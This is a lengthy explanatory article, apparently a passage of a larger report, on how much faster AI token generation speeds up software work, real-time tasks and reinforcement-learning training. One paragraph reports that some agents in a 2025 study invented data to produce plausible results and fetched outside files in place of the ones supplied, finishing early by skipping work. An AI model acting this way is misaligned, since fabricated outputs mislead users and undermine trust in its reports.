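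The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company coped mainly by having people check less. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that a program reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

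Pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. He and colleagues warn that these may have been harder changes in ways the data don't capture. They also consider the company a favourable case, because it didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

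These results show that the amount of human review is partly a policy choice. If a program approves most changes, generation takes up a larger share of the remaining time, and faster chips become more useful again. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects, as well as hard-to-maintain code.

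### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied to what extent faster coding leads to more finished software. They compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows how much each measure of output grew among developers who adopted three kinds of AI tool: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

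| Measure of output | Growth |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. How much a flood of code helps depends on how easily it can replace that effort, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If code and human effort count equally, with code at X times its old level and human effort H unchanged at 1, output is:

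output = (½ X^ρ + ½ H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law for a task in which generation takes half the time. Even unlimited code would then only double output. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is 0.25, so ρ is −3. In this example, unlimited code would then raise output by just 26 per cent, which is less than Amdahl's law predicts. One possible reason is that extra code slows the human part of the work, as the longer reviews in He and colleagues' study suggest.

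The gains shrank further once the software reached the public. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps during the first three months after launch did not increase. The new apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

Both studies looked at people who started using AI, which writes code much faster than they can, but neither measured the effect of faster token generation. Writing code no longer holds back releases, so making the same tools generate it ten times as fast would probably help little until the later stages speed up too.

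### Are fast tokens fast thought?

AI compares more favourably with people on speed when no human reviews its work, though by less than some arguments suggest. People sometimes conclude that AI must think millions of times faster than humans because a GPU's clock ticks about a billion times per second, while a neuron typically fires between 1 and 100 times per second.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a blog post, rejects this inference because a chip does nothing useful in a single clock cycle. On an A100, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to use the chip well takes about 100 microseconds. A model that needs 200 of these larger multiplications in sequence for each token takes 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second.

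The post goes further and argues that current models don't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. It estimates the brain's capacity at 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the same as an H100. A forward pass takes 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations, so a brain could run a language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. On this view, people produce words slowly because each one takes much more computation. The post's author adds in the comments that better tokens take longer. A model with fewer layers would be faster but worse, and GPT-3.5 generated tokens faster than the more capable GPT-4.

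The fastest services now exceed the figure of 50 tokens per second, but there is still a trade-off between speed and quality. The fastest current diffusion models score far below frontier models. The comparison of raw computing capacity is less convincing, because capacity doesn't determine how quickly a system solves a problem. A person has 10¹⁵ operations per second available, by the post's estimate, but still takes minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head.

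Steinhardt estimates that a forward pass takes 0.7 milliseconds and compares this with the roughly 250 milliseconds a person takes to read a word, which is about 360 times as long. At three quarters of a word per token, GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 25 milliseconds per word on the standard service, about 10 times as fast as a human reader, and 1.8 milliseconds on Ultrafast, about 140 times as fast. These ratios don't compare how fast models and people think, since a model may need hundreds of words of reasoning for something a person sees at a glance.

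A fairer test is how many tokens a model can generate before a person finishes the same task. An average GDPval task takes an expert seven hours. In that time, Sol could write 1.4 million tokens in sequence at the standard service's 54 tokens per second, or 19 million at 750. Recent models write between 10,000 and somewhat over 100,000 tokens of reasoning on a single problem, so even the standard service leaves plenty of time to use tools and correct mistakes. On short tasks, the model can be slower than the person. If a person answers a question in ten seconds, the standard service can generate only 540 tokens in that time, so a model that reasons for 2,000 tokens will finish later.

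One commenter on the post claims that whenever AI has managed to do a task at all, it has done it far faster than people. Another defends the weaker claim that any machine-learning system that matches human performance on a task can also do it significantly faster. The post's author cites chess as a counterexample to the broader claim. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers needed orders of magnitude more time to think than the best humans to play as well as they did. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to play at the world champion's level in normal time.

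The author also calls the broader claim a tautology. For example, few people would say that a chess program had mastered the game if it needed a week for each move, because it would lose on time. The rule may therefore fail for language models on problems that they can solve only with an extremely long search. But with the amount of reasoning that models do today, a model that can solve a problem that takes a person hours should usually finish first.

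### Agents and people on the same tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 professionals with four combinations of agent program and model on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents were 88.3 to 96.6 per cent faster. If this means that they took that much less time, they worked between 8.5 and 29 times as fast as an average person.

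However, the agents' work was worse. Some invented data to produce a plausible result, and some fetched other files from the internet when they couldn't read the ones they were given. An agent that skips the difficult part of a task will finish early, so part of the measured advantage comes from skipped work. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better work.

Wang and colleagues also recorded how professionals used AI. Those who used it for individual steps of their usual method worked 24.3 per cent more efficiently, while those who handed it whole tasks became 17.7 per cent slower, mostly because they had to check and debug the results. An AI tool can therefore produce a draft many times faster than a person and still delay the finished work.

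Evidence from companies suggests large time savings but is less reliable. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that in a study Perplexity co-authored on its own agent, the average completion time on matched tasks fell from 269 minutes to 36. PPC Land considers the matching sound but warns that Perplexity has an interest in the result.

METR studied 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its own technical staff in January 2026. It used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. These estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times the time people spent typing instructions and working with the agent, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as upper limits, since staff did some tasks only because AI made them easy, and the language model tended to overestimate the time without AI.

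These ratios measure how much of people's own time AI saves, not how soon the work is finished. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average, while each colleague averaged about one to one and a half. Someone who starts three slow agents and does other work while they run loses little of their own time, even if each agent takes an hour. Faster generation mainly lets such a person get results earlier and keep fewer jobs in mind.

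Controlled experiments on this question have become harder to run. A 2025 trial by METR found that AI made experienced open-source developers 19 per cent slower. METR (2026) calls the data from a newer experiment unreliable, partly because more developers refuse to take part if they have to do some tasks without AI. METR still thinks AI probably speeds developers up more in 2026 than it did before.

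### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. People often mistake this for a measure of how long the model can work. METR finds the horizon by testing the model on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve to how its success rate changes with task length.

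A two-hour horizon thus describes the difficulty of the work, not the model's speed. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it might complete a task of that length in 20 minutes, or take longer than a person. Faster chips wouldn't change its horizon as long as METR gave it the same number of tokens. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

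METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. Agents write code faster, but METR attributes more of this to their taking fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would build it up in stages, and they need to look up less. METR doesn't publish exact times because these depend heavily on which company runs the model and on the agent program.

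The horizon is still relevant to tasks whose steps depend on one another. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. One of the researchers behind the measure, writing for METR (2026), therefore describes it as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50 per cent success rate.

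The same post explains why a longer horizon doesn't translate directly into faster research. Calculating the gain would require knowing how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the model, checking its output and writing code themselves. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the share of work a model can take over. Even if the model needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated, and each will take a person longer to fix.

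## Where does a slow model fail instead of only keeping people waiting?

A slow model can fail when a task changes while the model is working on it. A ticket sells out or a car pulls into the lane, and an answer that was right two seconds ago is now wrong. The tasks behind METR's time horizon don't change in this way, so a correct answer is as useful after an hour as after a minute. Meta's *Gaia2* (2026) tests agents in simulated environments that keep changing while the agent works. GPT-5 had the highest overall score, at 42 per cent, but failed on the time-sensitive tasks.

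### Capability at a deadline

For such tasks, a success rate means little unless the time limit is also given. A model's capability at a deadline is the chance that it gives a correct answer before the deadline. If its slow answers are as accurate as its quick ones, its capability equals its accuracy multiplied by the chance that it finishes in time.

Suppose a fast model always answers within a second and is right 60 per cent of the time. A slower model is right 90 per cent of the time, but it finishes 10 per cent of its answers within 2 seconds, 40 per cent within 4, 80 per cent within 8 and all within 16.

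| Time allowed | Fast model | Slow model | Slow model on hardware twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 60% | 9% | 36% |
| 4 s | 60% | 36% | 72% |
| 8 s | 60% | 72% | 90% |
| 16 s | 60% | 90% | 90% |

The weaker model scores higher than the slow one at 2 and 4 seconds but lower at 8 and 16. Doubling the slow model's speed puts it ahead at 4 seconds too, but it still scores lower at 2, and its score at 16 seconds doesn't change.

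### Decisions that go out of date

Many programs keep applying a model's last answer until a new one arrives. A call centre's software, for example, has to pause the recording while a customer reads out card details, and a late answer leaves the recorder running. Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, therefore measure the share of time during which the decision in force is correct. As long as each answer arrives before the right decision changes again, their analysis gives roughly:

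share of time correct = accuracy × (1 − delay ÷ average time between changes)

Researchers tested models on eight simulated scenarios from software debugging, an assembly station, support calls and a presenter's voice commands. GPT-6 Astra, at its lowest reasoning effort, was right 99.9 per cent of the time if delay didn't count, with a median response time of 2.35 seconds. Jev, a commercial model that returns a choice instead of free text, was right 62.4 per cent of the time but responded in 0.23 seconds.

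When new information arrived every 2 seconds, the right decision changed about every 5 seconds, and the formula gives 60 per cent for Jev and 55 for Astra. When new information arrived every 8 seconds, the formula gives 62 per cent for Jev and 89 for Astra, close to the measured 61.6 and 87.5. By this calculation, Astra does better than Jev once the right decision lasts about six seconds on average.

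Jev scored 58.5 per cent and Astra 49.5 per cent, averaged over intervals from 0.5 to 8 seconds. Astra's decision was out of date 47 per cent of the time, so faster hardware would help it a great deal. Faster hardware would hardly help Jev, which lost time mostly to wrong answers.

Lin and Wang also replayed the recorded answers to test what happens when a slow model corrects a fast one. The best pair, Perplexity's fast decision model with corrections from Astra, was right 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 63.4 for the fast model alone. The combination needs a rule that a late correction can't replace an answer based on newer information. With new information every second, Jev alone scored 56.7 per cent. Letting GPT-5.6 Terra, a slower model, overwrite Jev's newer answers lowered this to 49.4. With the rule, the pair scored 56.7, so the slower model's corrections didn't help at that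 pace.

### Fighting games and trading

*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on two tasks. In a trading simulation, whenever the gap between buying and selling prices exceeded 2 per cent, a model decided whether to trade, and faster responses got better prices. In the fighting game Street Fighter, the models played against one another and earned Elo ratings, which rise with wins. Storing the weights in fewer bits made each model faster but less accurate.

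| Task | Model | Time per decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | 14B, 16-bit | 1,302 ms | +17.2% in a day |
| Trading | 14B, 8-bit | 801 ms | +23.1% |
| Trading | 14B, a fifth of layers in 4-bit | 713 ms | +26.5% |
| Trading | 14B, 4-bit | 489 ms | 0% |
| Trading | 7B, 8-bit | 394 ms | −12.9% |
| Street Fighter | 7B, 8-bit | 394 ms | Elo −0.44 |
| Street Fighter | 3B, 8-bit | 222 ms | Elo 2.19 |
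| Street Fighter | 3B, 30% of layers in 4-bit | 195 ms | Elo 5.99 |
| Street Fighter | 1.5B, 8-bit | 142 ms | Elo −1.25 |

In both tasks, the best model was neither the fastest nor the most accurate. Speed mattered more in Street Fighter than in trading, but each move takes about 200 milliseconds to play out, so a model gains nothing by deciding faster than that. A 3B model reached this limit on a single consumer GPU, after which only better decisions would improve its play.

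The trading profits don't show what a model would earn in real markets. They come from two stocks on one day in 2024, and Kang and colleagues note that other traders close such price gaps within milliseconds, so a model that takes 713 milliseconds would act far too late. Faster chips may not solve this, because a trader's deadline depends on how fast its competitors are, and they can buy the same chips. Gwern notes that a lead of a nanosecond can be enough to win most trades.

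### A fast model that reads a slow model's notes

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether two models could share the work in three simple games: crossing a busy road, steering a snake towards food, and cooking with a partner. They measured time in tokens, so the results don't depend on hardware. Each game advanced one step whenever the model had generated a set number of tokens, whether or not it had chosen an action.

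DeepSeek V3 answered at every step without long reasoning. DeepSeek R1 reasoned at length and planned several steps. AgileThinker ran both at once, and V3 could read R1's unfinished reasoning before each move. The table gives average scores over the three games at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best result observed.

| Tokens per game step | Fast model | Slow model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
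| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The slow model did more than twice as well as the fast one at 32,000 tokens per step, but it was nearly useless at 4,000 because it was still planning for a situation that no longer existed. The combined system lost about a third of its score over the same range. Cutting off R1's reasoning at a token limit worked worse than using V3, since R1 usually hadn't chosen a move by then.

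These games ran slowly. When Wen and colleagues repeated the test in real time, each step lasted six minutes, long enough for DeepSeek's service to generate about 8,000 tokens. At five moves per second, as in Street Fighter, 8,000 tokens per move would require 40,000 tokens per second. That is more than twice the speed of the Taalas chip, which runs a far smaller model. Faster hardware hasn't made this much reasoning possible between moves, so a player of such games needs either a division of labour or a model that reasons much less.

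### Frontier models against a running clock

More recent tests show how much of the problem is speed. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) had models play 100 small visual games with a mouse and keyboard. In one, the model had to enter a code by clicking keys that kept moving. The researchers could slow the games down or pause them while the model thought. The table shows how many games GPT-6 Astra solved at two levels of reasoning effort.

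| Game speed | Low effort | Highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 9% |
| 4 times slower | – | 17% |
| 16 times slower | – | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Paused while the model thinks | 58% | 75% |

Extra reasoning improved results by 17 percentage points when the game paused for the model, but by only one point when it kept running. One of the researchers, who also hadn't seen the games before, solved 9 of 20 at normal speed.

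Slowing the game 16-fold gives a model as much extra time as speeding up its whole response 16-fold. Ultrafast's top speed-up for Sol is close to 16-fold, so similar hardware for Astra might remove much of the failure. However, network delays and the time needed to process each screenshot would limit the gain.

Astra could also compensate for its slowness by writing code. When Aggarwal and Welleck allowed this, it solved 31 per cent of the games at normal speed. For the moving keys, it wrote a script that found each key by comparing images and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. This lets the model plan slowly and leave the fast reactions to a script, but it works only if the script can recognise what matters on the screen.

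*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found similar losses on 50 games and web tasks, such as winning an auction before bidding closes. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70 per cent of the tasks when the clock paused during its reasoning, but 14 per cent when the clock kept running. More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 42 to 58 per cent with the clock paused, but lowered it from 16 to 8 per cent with the clock running.

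Under time pressure, people did better than models in games, succeeding 72 per cent of the time compared with 32 for the best model. But they succeeded on only 7 per cent of the web tasks, compared with 52 for Astra, probably because Astra could work through unfamiliar and detailed instructions more quickly. If most of the work is reading, a model that takes several seconds per action can therefore still meet a deadline that a person would miss.

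Tang and colleagues used another model to classify 2,326 failed attempts and attributed 41 per cent of them to poor handling of time. In the board game Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote down the limit of 10 seconds per move, then spent 12.5 seconds checking coordinates. Either faster hardware or stopping earlier would have kept that move within the limit. Speed alone wasn't enough, since Jev responded in under a second but succeeded on all three attempts at only 8 per cent of the tasks.

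### Training with the clock running

Developers normally train reasoning models on tasks that wait for an answer, so the models don't learn when to stop thinking and act. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on versions of Frogger and Snake that kept running while it reasoned. They also added each new game position to the model's context during its reasoning and gradually tightened the time limit from 1,600 tokens per step. The table shows how each change affected the average reward in Snake.

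| Training method | 200 tokens per step | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Game keeps running | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Also shows new positions during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Also tightens the limit gradually | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

All four versions used the same model and the same number of tokens per step, so faster hardware doesn't explain the improvement. At 50 tokens per step, five moves per second would require only 250 tokens per second, which existing services can reach. On a type of Snake task not used in training, the full method scored 0.89 at 200 tokens and 0.60 at 50, so some of the skill carried over.

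In the same tests, AgileThinker lost 60 per cent of its reward on the trained tasks as the token limit fell from 400 to 50, while the new method lost 18 per cent. This is weak evidence against dividing the work between two models, because both halves of AgileThinker started from a small model trained on games that waited for the model to respond. The experiment also covers only two simple games, and nobody yet knows whether the new method would work as well for a frontier model in an unfamiliar situation.

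### Robots and speech

A robot needs new commands many times per second, whether or not its model has finished reasoning. Suppose an arm needs 50 commands per second, or one every 20 milliseconds. In that time, GPT-5.6 Sol generates about one token on the standard service and 15 on Ultrafast. Both are too few to reason about each command.

One remedy is to let a slow model choose the goal, such as which cup to lift, while a small, fast controller corrects a robot arm's movements. Gwern argues that speed, accuracy and intelligence can partly make up for one another in a controller, so even a crude robot hand can do surprising things if it reacts within milliseconds.

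A model can also plan a series of commands at once. Aggarwal and Welleck describe two ways robotics methods deal with delay. The robot can carry out one series while the model computes the next, or the model can predict what state the robot will be in when the new commands take effect. If each computation takes 300 milliseconds, the arm carries out 15 commands of the old series in the meantime, and the new series has to start from wherever the arm is by then.

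This keeps the arm moving smoothly, but it doesn't make the model react sooner. If someone moves the cup just after the camera takes a picture, the model won't see the change until it starts its next computation 300 milliseconds later, and it needs another 300 to respond. For up to 0.6 seconds, the arm reaches for the wrong place unless the fast controller can see the cup too.

In conversation, too, lags of a fraction of a second can disrupt people as they speak, according to earlier research cited by Lin and Wang. In half a second, Sol can generate 27 tokens on its standard service and 375 on Ultrafast, not counting network delay. Companies therefore offer live models, such as GPT-Realtime-2, that process speech as it arrives. When Tang and colleagues counted the same amount of time per token for every model, both live models completed fewer tasks than any of the four ordinary models. A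 live model can keep a conversation going while a stronger model works on a hard question, but the caller still has to wait for the stronger model's answer.

A longer delay in spoken or written instructions may only slow people down. Lin and Wang cite a study in which people following step-by-step guidance worked 12 per cent slower when the instructions lagged by 1.65 seconds and 26 per cent slower at 3 seconds.

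### Three days for one problem

A mathematical problem doesn't change while a model works on it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. The systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes this requirement as an additional burden. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, or 3 per cent.

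Each system had one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time, according to Epoch AI (2026). At 54 tokens per second, a model can write 14 million tokens in sequence in 72 hours, far more than recent models typically write for a problem.

Money was probably the tighter limit. In Aggarwal and Welleck's games, Astra's average attempt took 7.2 minutes and cost $4.50. At that rate, $300 would last eight hours. The comparison is rough, because the games involve many screenshots and a proof attempt may spend hours running Lean or other programs, which uses few tokens. If the money ran out first, a model that generated tokens ten times as fast at the same price would have spent its $300 in under an hour and done no more reasoning.

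## Does slow generation hold back training?

Slow generation can also limit what a model learns during training, because developers train reasoning models and agents partly on the models' own attempts at tasks.

### Training in rounds

In reinforcement learning, each round has four steps:

1. The current model generates rollouts, which are complete attempts at a batch of tasks.
2. A grader, such as a program that runs tests, scores each rollout.
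3. The training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.
4. The chips that generate text load the new weights.

In the basic version, known as synchronous training, the next round can't begin until the updated model is ready. The rounds therefore form a chain of dependent steps:

training time ≈ number of updates × (slowest rollout + grading + update)

*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on mathematics with 1,000 updates, using rollouts that took minutes. If each update had to wait 8 hours for its slowest rollout, 1,000 updates would take 333 days, even with instant grading and updating. Generating tokens 14 times as fast would reduce this to about 24 days, but only if the model spent all 8 hours generating. If it spent half that time waiting for tools, training would still take 179 days.

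### How much of the time goes on rollouts?

Rollouts take up most of the time in current training. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) found that they took 63 to 87 per cent of each round in three large training jobs. The highest figure was for Kimi K2, a model from Moonshot AI, where many of the researchers work. By Amdahl's law, making rollouts 14 times as fast would make that whole job 5.2 times as fast.

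The share rises as answers get longer. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84 per cent for a coding model and 91 per cent for a mathematics model when answers could run to 16,000 tokens, and over 95 per cent when they could run to 32,000 or more. *ROSE* (2026) reports over 70 per cent for agents, including their tool calls, and *TAILROLL* (2026) reports 50 to 76 per cent.

### Waiting for the longest rollout

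In Qin and colleagues' data, answers in the same training job ranged from a few hundred tokens to 96,000. At 50 tokens per second, the longest would take 32 minutes to generate. In a synchronous round, the chips that handled the short answers sit idle until the longest one is finished.

In an example from *BatchGen* (2026), 16 GPUs generated 256 rollouts with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The last eight or fewer rollouts, each longer than 40,000 tokens, accounted for 30 to 80 per cent of the rollout time. In *History Rhymes*, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76 per cent of the rollout phase. *TIDE* (2026) calculates that systems whose GPUs alternate between generating and training reach 57 to 83 per cent of the best possible throughput.

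Adding more chips of the same kind mostly adds idle capacity, because a small batch takes nearly as long as a larger one. Agents are a partial exception, because they process new input after every tool call and compete for chips to do it. When *ROSE* gave an 8-billion-weight agent more GPUs, average rollout time fell from 607 to 435 seconds.

### Finishing the last rollouts sooner

Better scheduling can recover some of the lost time. The most common training method generates a group of 8 to 16 answers to each question, and answers in a group tend to have similar lengths. Qin and colleagues generate one answer per group early, use it to predict how long the others will be, and start the ones they expect to be longest first. Their system also moves unfinished answers to less busy GPUs.

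Speculative decoding, in which the large model checks tokens drafted by a faster method, suits the end of a round. *Beat the long tail* (2025) points out that GPUs have spare computing capacity once only a few rollouts are running. An ordinary draft model would become less accurate as training changed the large model, but the system can copy drafts from other answers instead. In a simulation by Qin and colleagues, copying only from an answer's own earlier text yielded 1.70 tokens per pass, and also copying from 15 other answers to the same question yielded 2.53. *SRT* (2026) takes drafts from the model's earlier attempts at the same question. Speculative decoding doesn't change the distribution of the output, so it doesn't make the training data worse.

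Another option is to split each remaining rollout across the idle GPUs, as *BatchGen* does. Qin and colleagues find that this often helps little and can slow generation down, because the GPUs have to exchange data between servers. The fixed delays that limit inference speed for users therefore also limit it in training.

### Learning from outdated rollouts

A developer can save more time by letting the model learn from rollouts that an older version wrote. The simplest way is to generate enough rollouts for several updates in each round. With 16 updates per round, the 8-hour example needs 63 rounds instead of 1,000 and takes 21 days instead of 333. By the last of the 16 updates, however, the model has changed 15 times since it wrote the rollouts.

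Piché and colleagues tested different numbers of updates per round. With 8 or 16, their model learned as much from each rollout as it did with their own method. With 32, it learned more slowly and training became unstable, and with 64, training failed.

Asynchronous training gets rid of the rounds. Some chips generate rollouts continuously, while others update the model as soon as they have a full batch. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) interrupts unfinished rollouts when new weights arrive, then continues them with the updated model. The beginning of a long rollout can therefore come from a much older version of the model than the end. PipelineRL, built by Piché and colleagues, works similarly.

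AReaL limits how outdated its rollouts can be by controlling when new ones start:

⌊(N − 1) / B⌋ ≤ i + η

Here N is the number of rollouts started, B is the number used per update, i is the number of updates completed, η is the permitted lag in updates, and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose B is 100 and η is 4. After ten updates, the system can have started at most 1,500 rollouts, 400 more than it needs to complete the next update. Setting η to zero makes training synchronous again.

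Both systems also correct for tokens written by older versions of the model. If the current model is half as likely to write a token as the version that wrote it, that token counts half as much in the update. Very large corrections make learning erratic, so Piché and colleagues capped them at a factor of five.

*APRIL* (2025) describes a compromise between the two approaches. It keeps the rounds, but once enough rollouts have finished, it stops the rest and resumes them in a later round.

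| Source | Method | Reported gain | Reported effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Synchronous, better scheduling and drafts | 1.4 to 2.0 times the rollout throughput | No outdated data |
| *APRIL* | Pausing and resuming | Up to 1.44 times the rollout throughput | Up to 8% higher final accuracy |
| Fu and colleagues | Asynchronous | Up to 2.8 times the training speed | Equal or better |
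| Piché and colleagues | Asynchronous | About twice the learning speed | Similar to comparable models |

The developers of each system ran these tests themselves, using different models and baselines. Piché and colleagues partly estimated the speed of the conventional training they used as a baseline.

### The cost of outdated data

Qin and colleagues argue that asynchronous training can make the final model worse and errors harder to trace. Short rollouts also finish first, so they can be overrepresented early in training. Fu and colleagues found no loss of quality, but they tested models with up to 32 billion weights on mathematics and programming.

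*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) suggests that outdated data does some harm, at least when unfiltered. The study distinguishes the lag that builds up while the model writes a rollout from the lag while the finished rollout waits to be used. Rejecting the most outdated rollouts gave better results on mathematics than unfiltered asynchronous training, and kept most of the time that asynchronous training saves.

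*INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, describes discarding rollouts that span too many versions of the model. This filtering is harder to justify when the important rollouts are long, because if a hard task always takes longer than the limit allows, the model never learns from a complete attempt at it.

### What if a rollout takes weeks?

In the Latent Space interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown described models that think for three minutes, then three hours, then three weeks. Researchers can run some experiments in parallel, but they often need one result before they can choose the next experiment. If each evaluation takes three weeks, they learn slowly no matter how many chips they have. Brown called this the strongest case for long timelines, the view that very capable AI is still far away.

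Chengxi Taylor of General Reasoning applies the concern to training in *Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026), a talk with her co-founder. In her experience, a lag of up to eight updates is normally acceptable. If rollouts took weeks, training would reach that limit before they finished, and the training chips would have to wait.

The size of the problem follows from a formula in *PipelineRL*. The largest lag is roughly the duration of the longest rollout divided by the time between updates. If the model is to learn from its longest rollouts, the minimum training time is therefore:

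training time ≥ number of updates × longest rollout ÷ permitted lag

The table applies this to 1,000 updates. It assumes unlimited chips and ignores the time for grading and updating.

| Longest rollout | Synchronous, one update per round | Lag of up to 8 updates | Lag of up to 50 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 333 days | 42 days | 7 days |
| 1 week | 19 years | 2.4 years | 140 days |
| 3 weeks | 58 years | 7.2 years | 420 days |

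A lag of 50 updates may be realistic. The oldest tokens in Piché and colleagues' main experiment were about that far behind and did no visible harm, probably because most tokens were much more recent. But that experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in minutes, and the same lag may do harm when training an agent that works for a week.

Faster generation would help a great deal in these cases. If a one-week rollout consisted only of generation, making it 14 times as fast would cut the 2.4 years at a lag of eight to 63 days. Faster generation would save little time if the model had to wait for a physical experiment. Brown's example is drug discovery, where it takes a long time to find out whether a drug extends human life.

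### Ways around long rollouts

Taylor proposes training a second network, called a value model, to estimate partway through a rollout how well it will turn out. The main model can then learn from the estimate without waiting for the task to end, but it also learns from the value model's mistakes.

Developers can also train on shorter tasks and rely on the skills carrying over to longer ones. In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Nathan Lambert infers from OpenAI's description of its research agent, Deep Research, that developers train such agents on the individual skills a long task requires. The agents then handle the whole task with instructions and more running time. If he is right, a model can work for hours once deployed without having trained on rollouts that long.

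Lambert is mildly pessimistic about training on the results of very long tasks. He expects rollouts of 1 million to 100 million tokens, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for the methods he describes as current. Generating 100 million tokens takes 23 days at 50 tokens per second and 37 hours at 750. He thinks learning algorithms may come to tolerate much older data, but he considers rare rewards the harder problem, since one grade at the end gives little information about which of the many steps were good.

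### Has progress slowed?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a related concern in *Questions about the Future of AI* (2025). If an agent has to work for two hours before anyone can grade the result, each grade takes far more computation than before. Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) that models may learn less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens from their longest chains of reasoning. Faster chips would address this concern only if they also made tokens cheaper, because the concern is about cost rather than waiting time.

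A year later, in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, Patel noted that progress had still been fast and offered a prize for the best explanation. Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, suggests that companies may be using their computing power much more efficiently, partly by fixing bugs. He also suggests that models may have improved in ways that need little extra computation, such as becoming more persistent. He admits that progress in underlying intelligence could be slowing without anyone noticing.

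Others expected the problem to come later or be manageable. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Redwood Research considers it possible that reinforcement learning will lengthen training runs but doesn't expect this in the short term. Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* describes slower research as a fundamental but not insurmountable bottleneck with tasks that take weeks or months. Brown himself notes that models are learning to do more with the same amount of thinking.

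METR found that agents usually complete tasks faster than people, so the time a task takes a person also overstates how long a rollout has to be. An agent five times as fast would finish a person's 40-hour working week in 8 hours, which puts it in the first row of the table rather than the second.

Nobody appears to have published measurements of training with rollouts that last days or weeks. Taylor's warning is based on her company's experience with shorter rollouts, and the successful tests of asynchronous training used mathematics and programming problems. At 50 tokens per second, a one-week rollout would last 315 times as long as the longest answers in Qin and colleagues' data.
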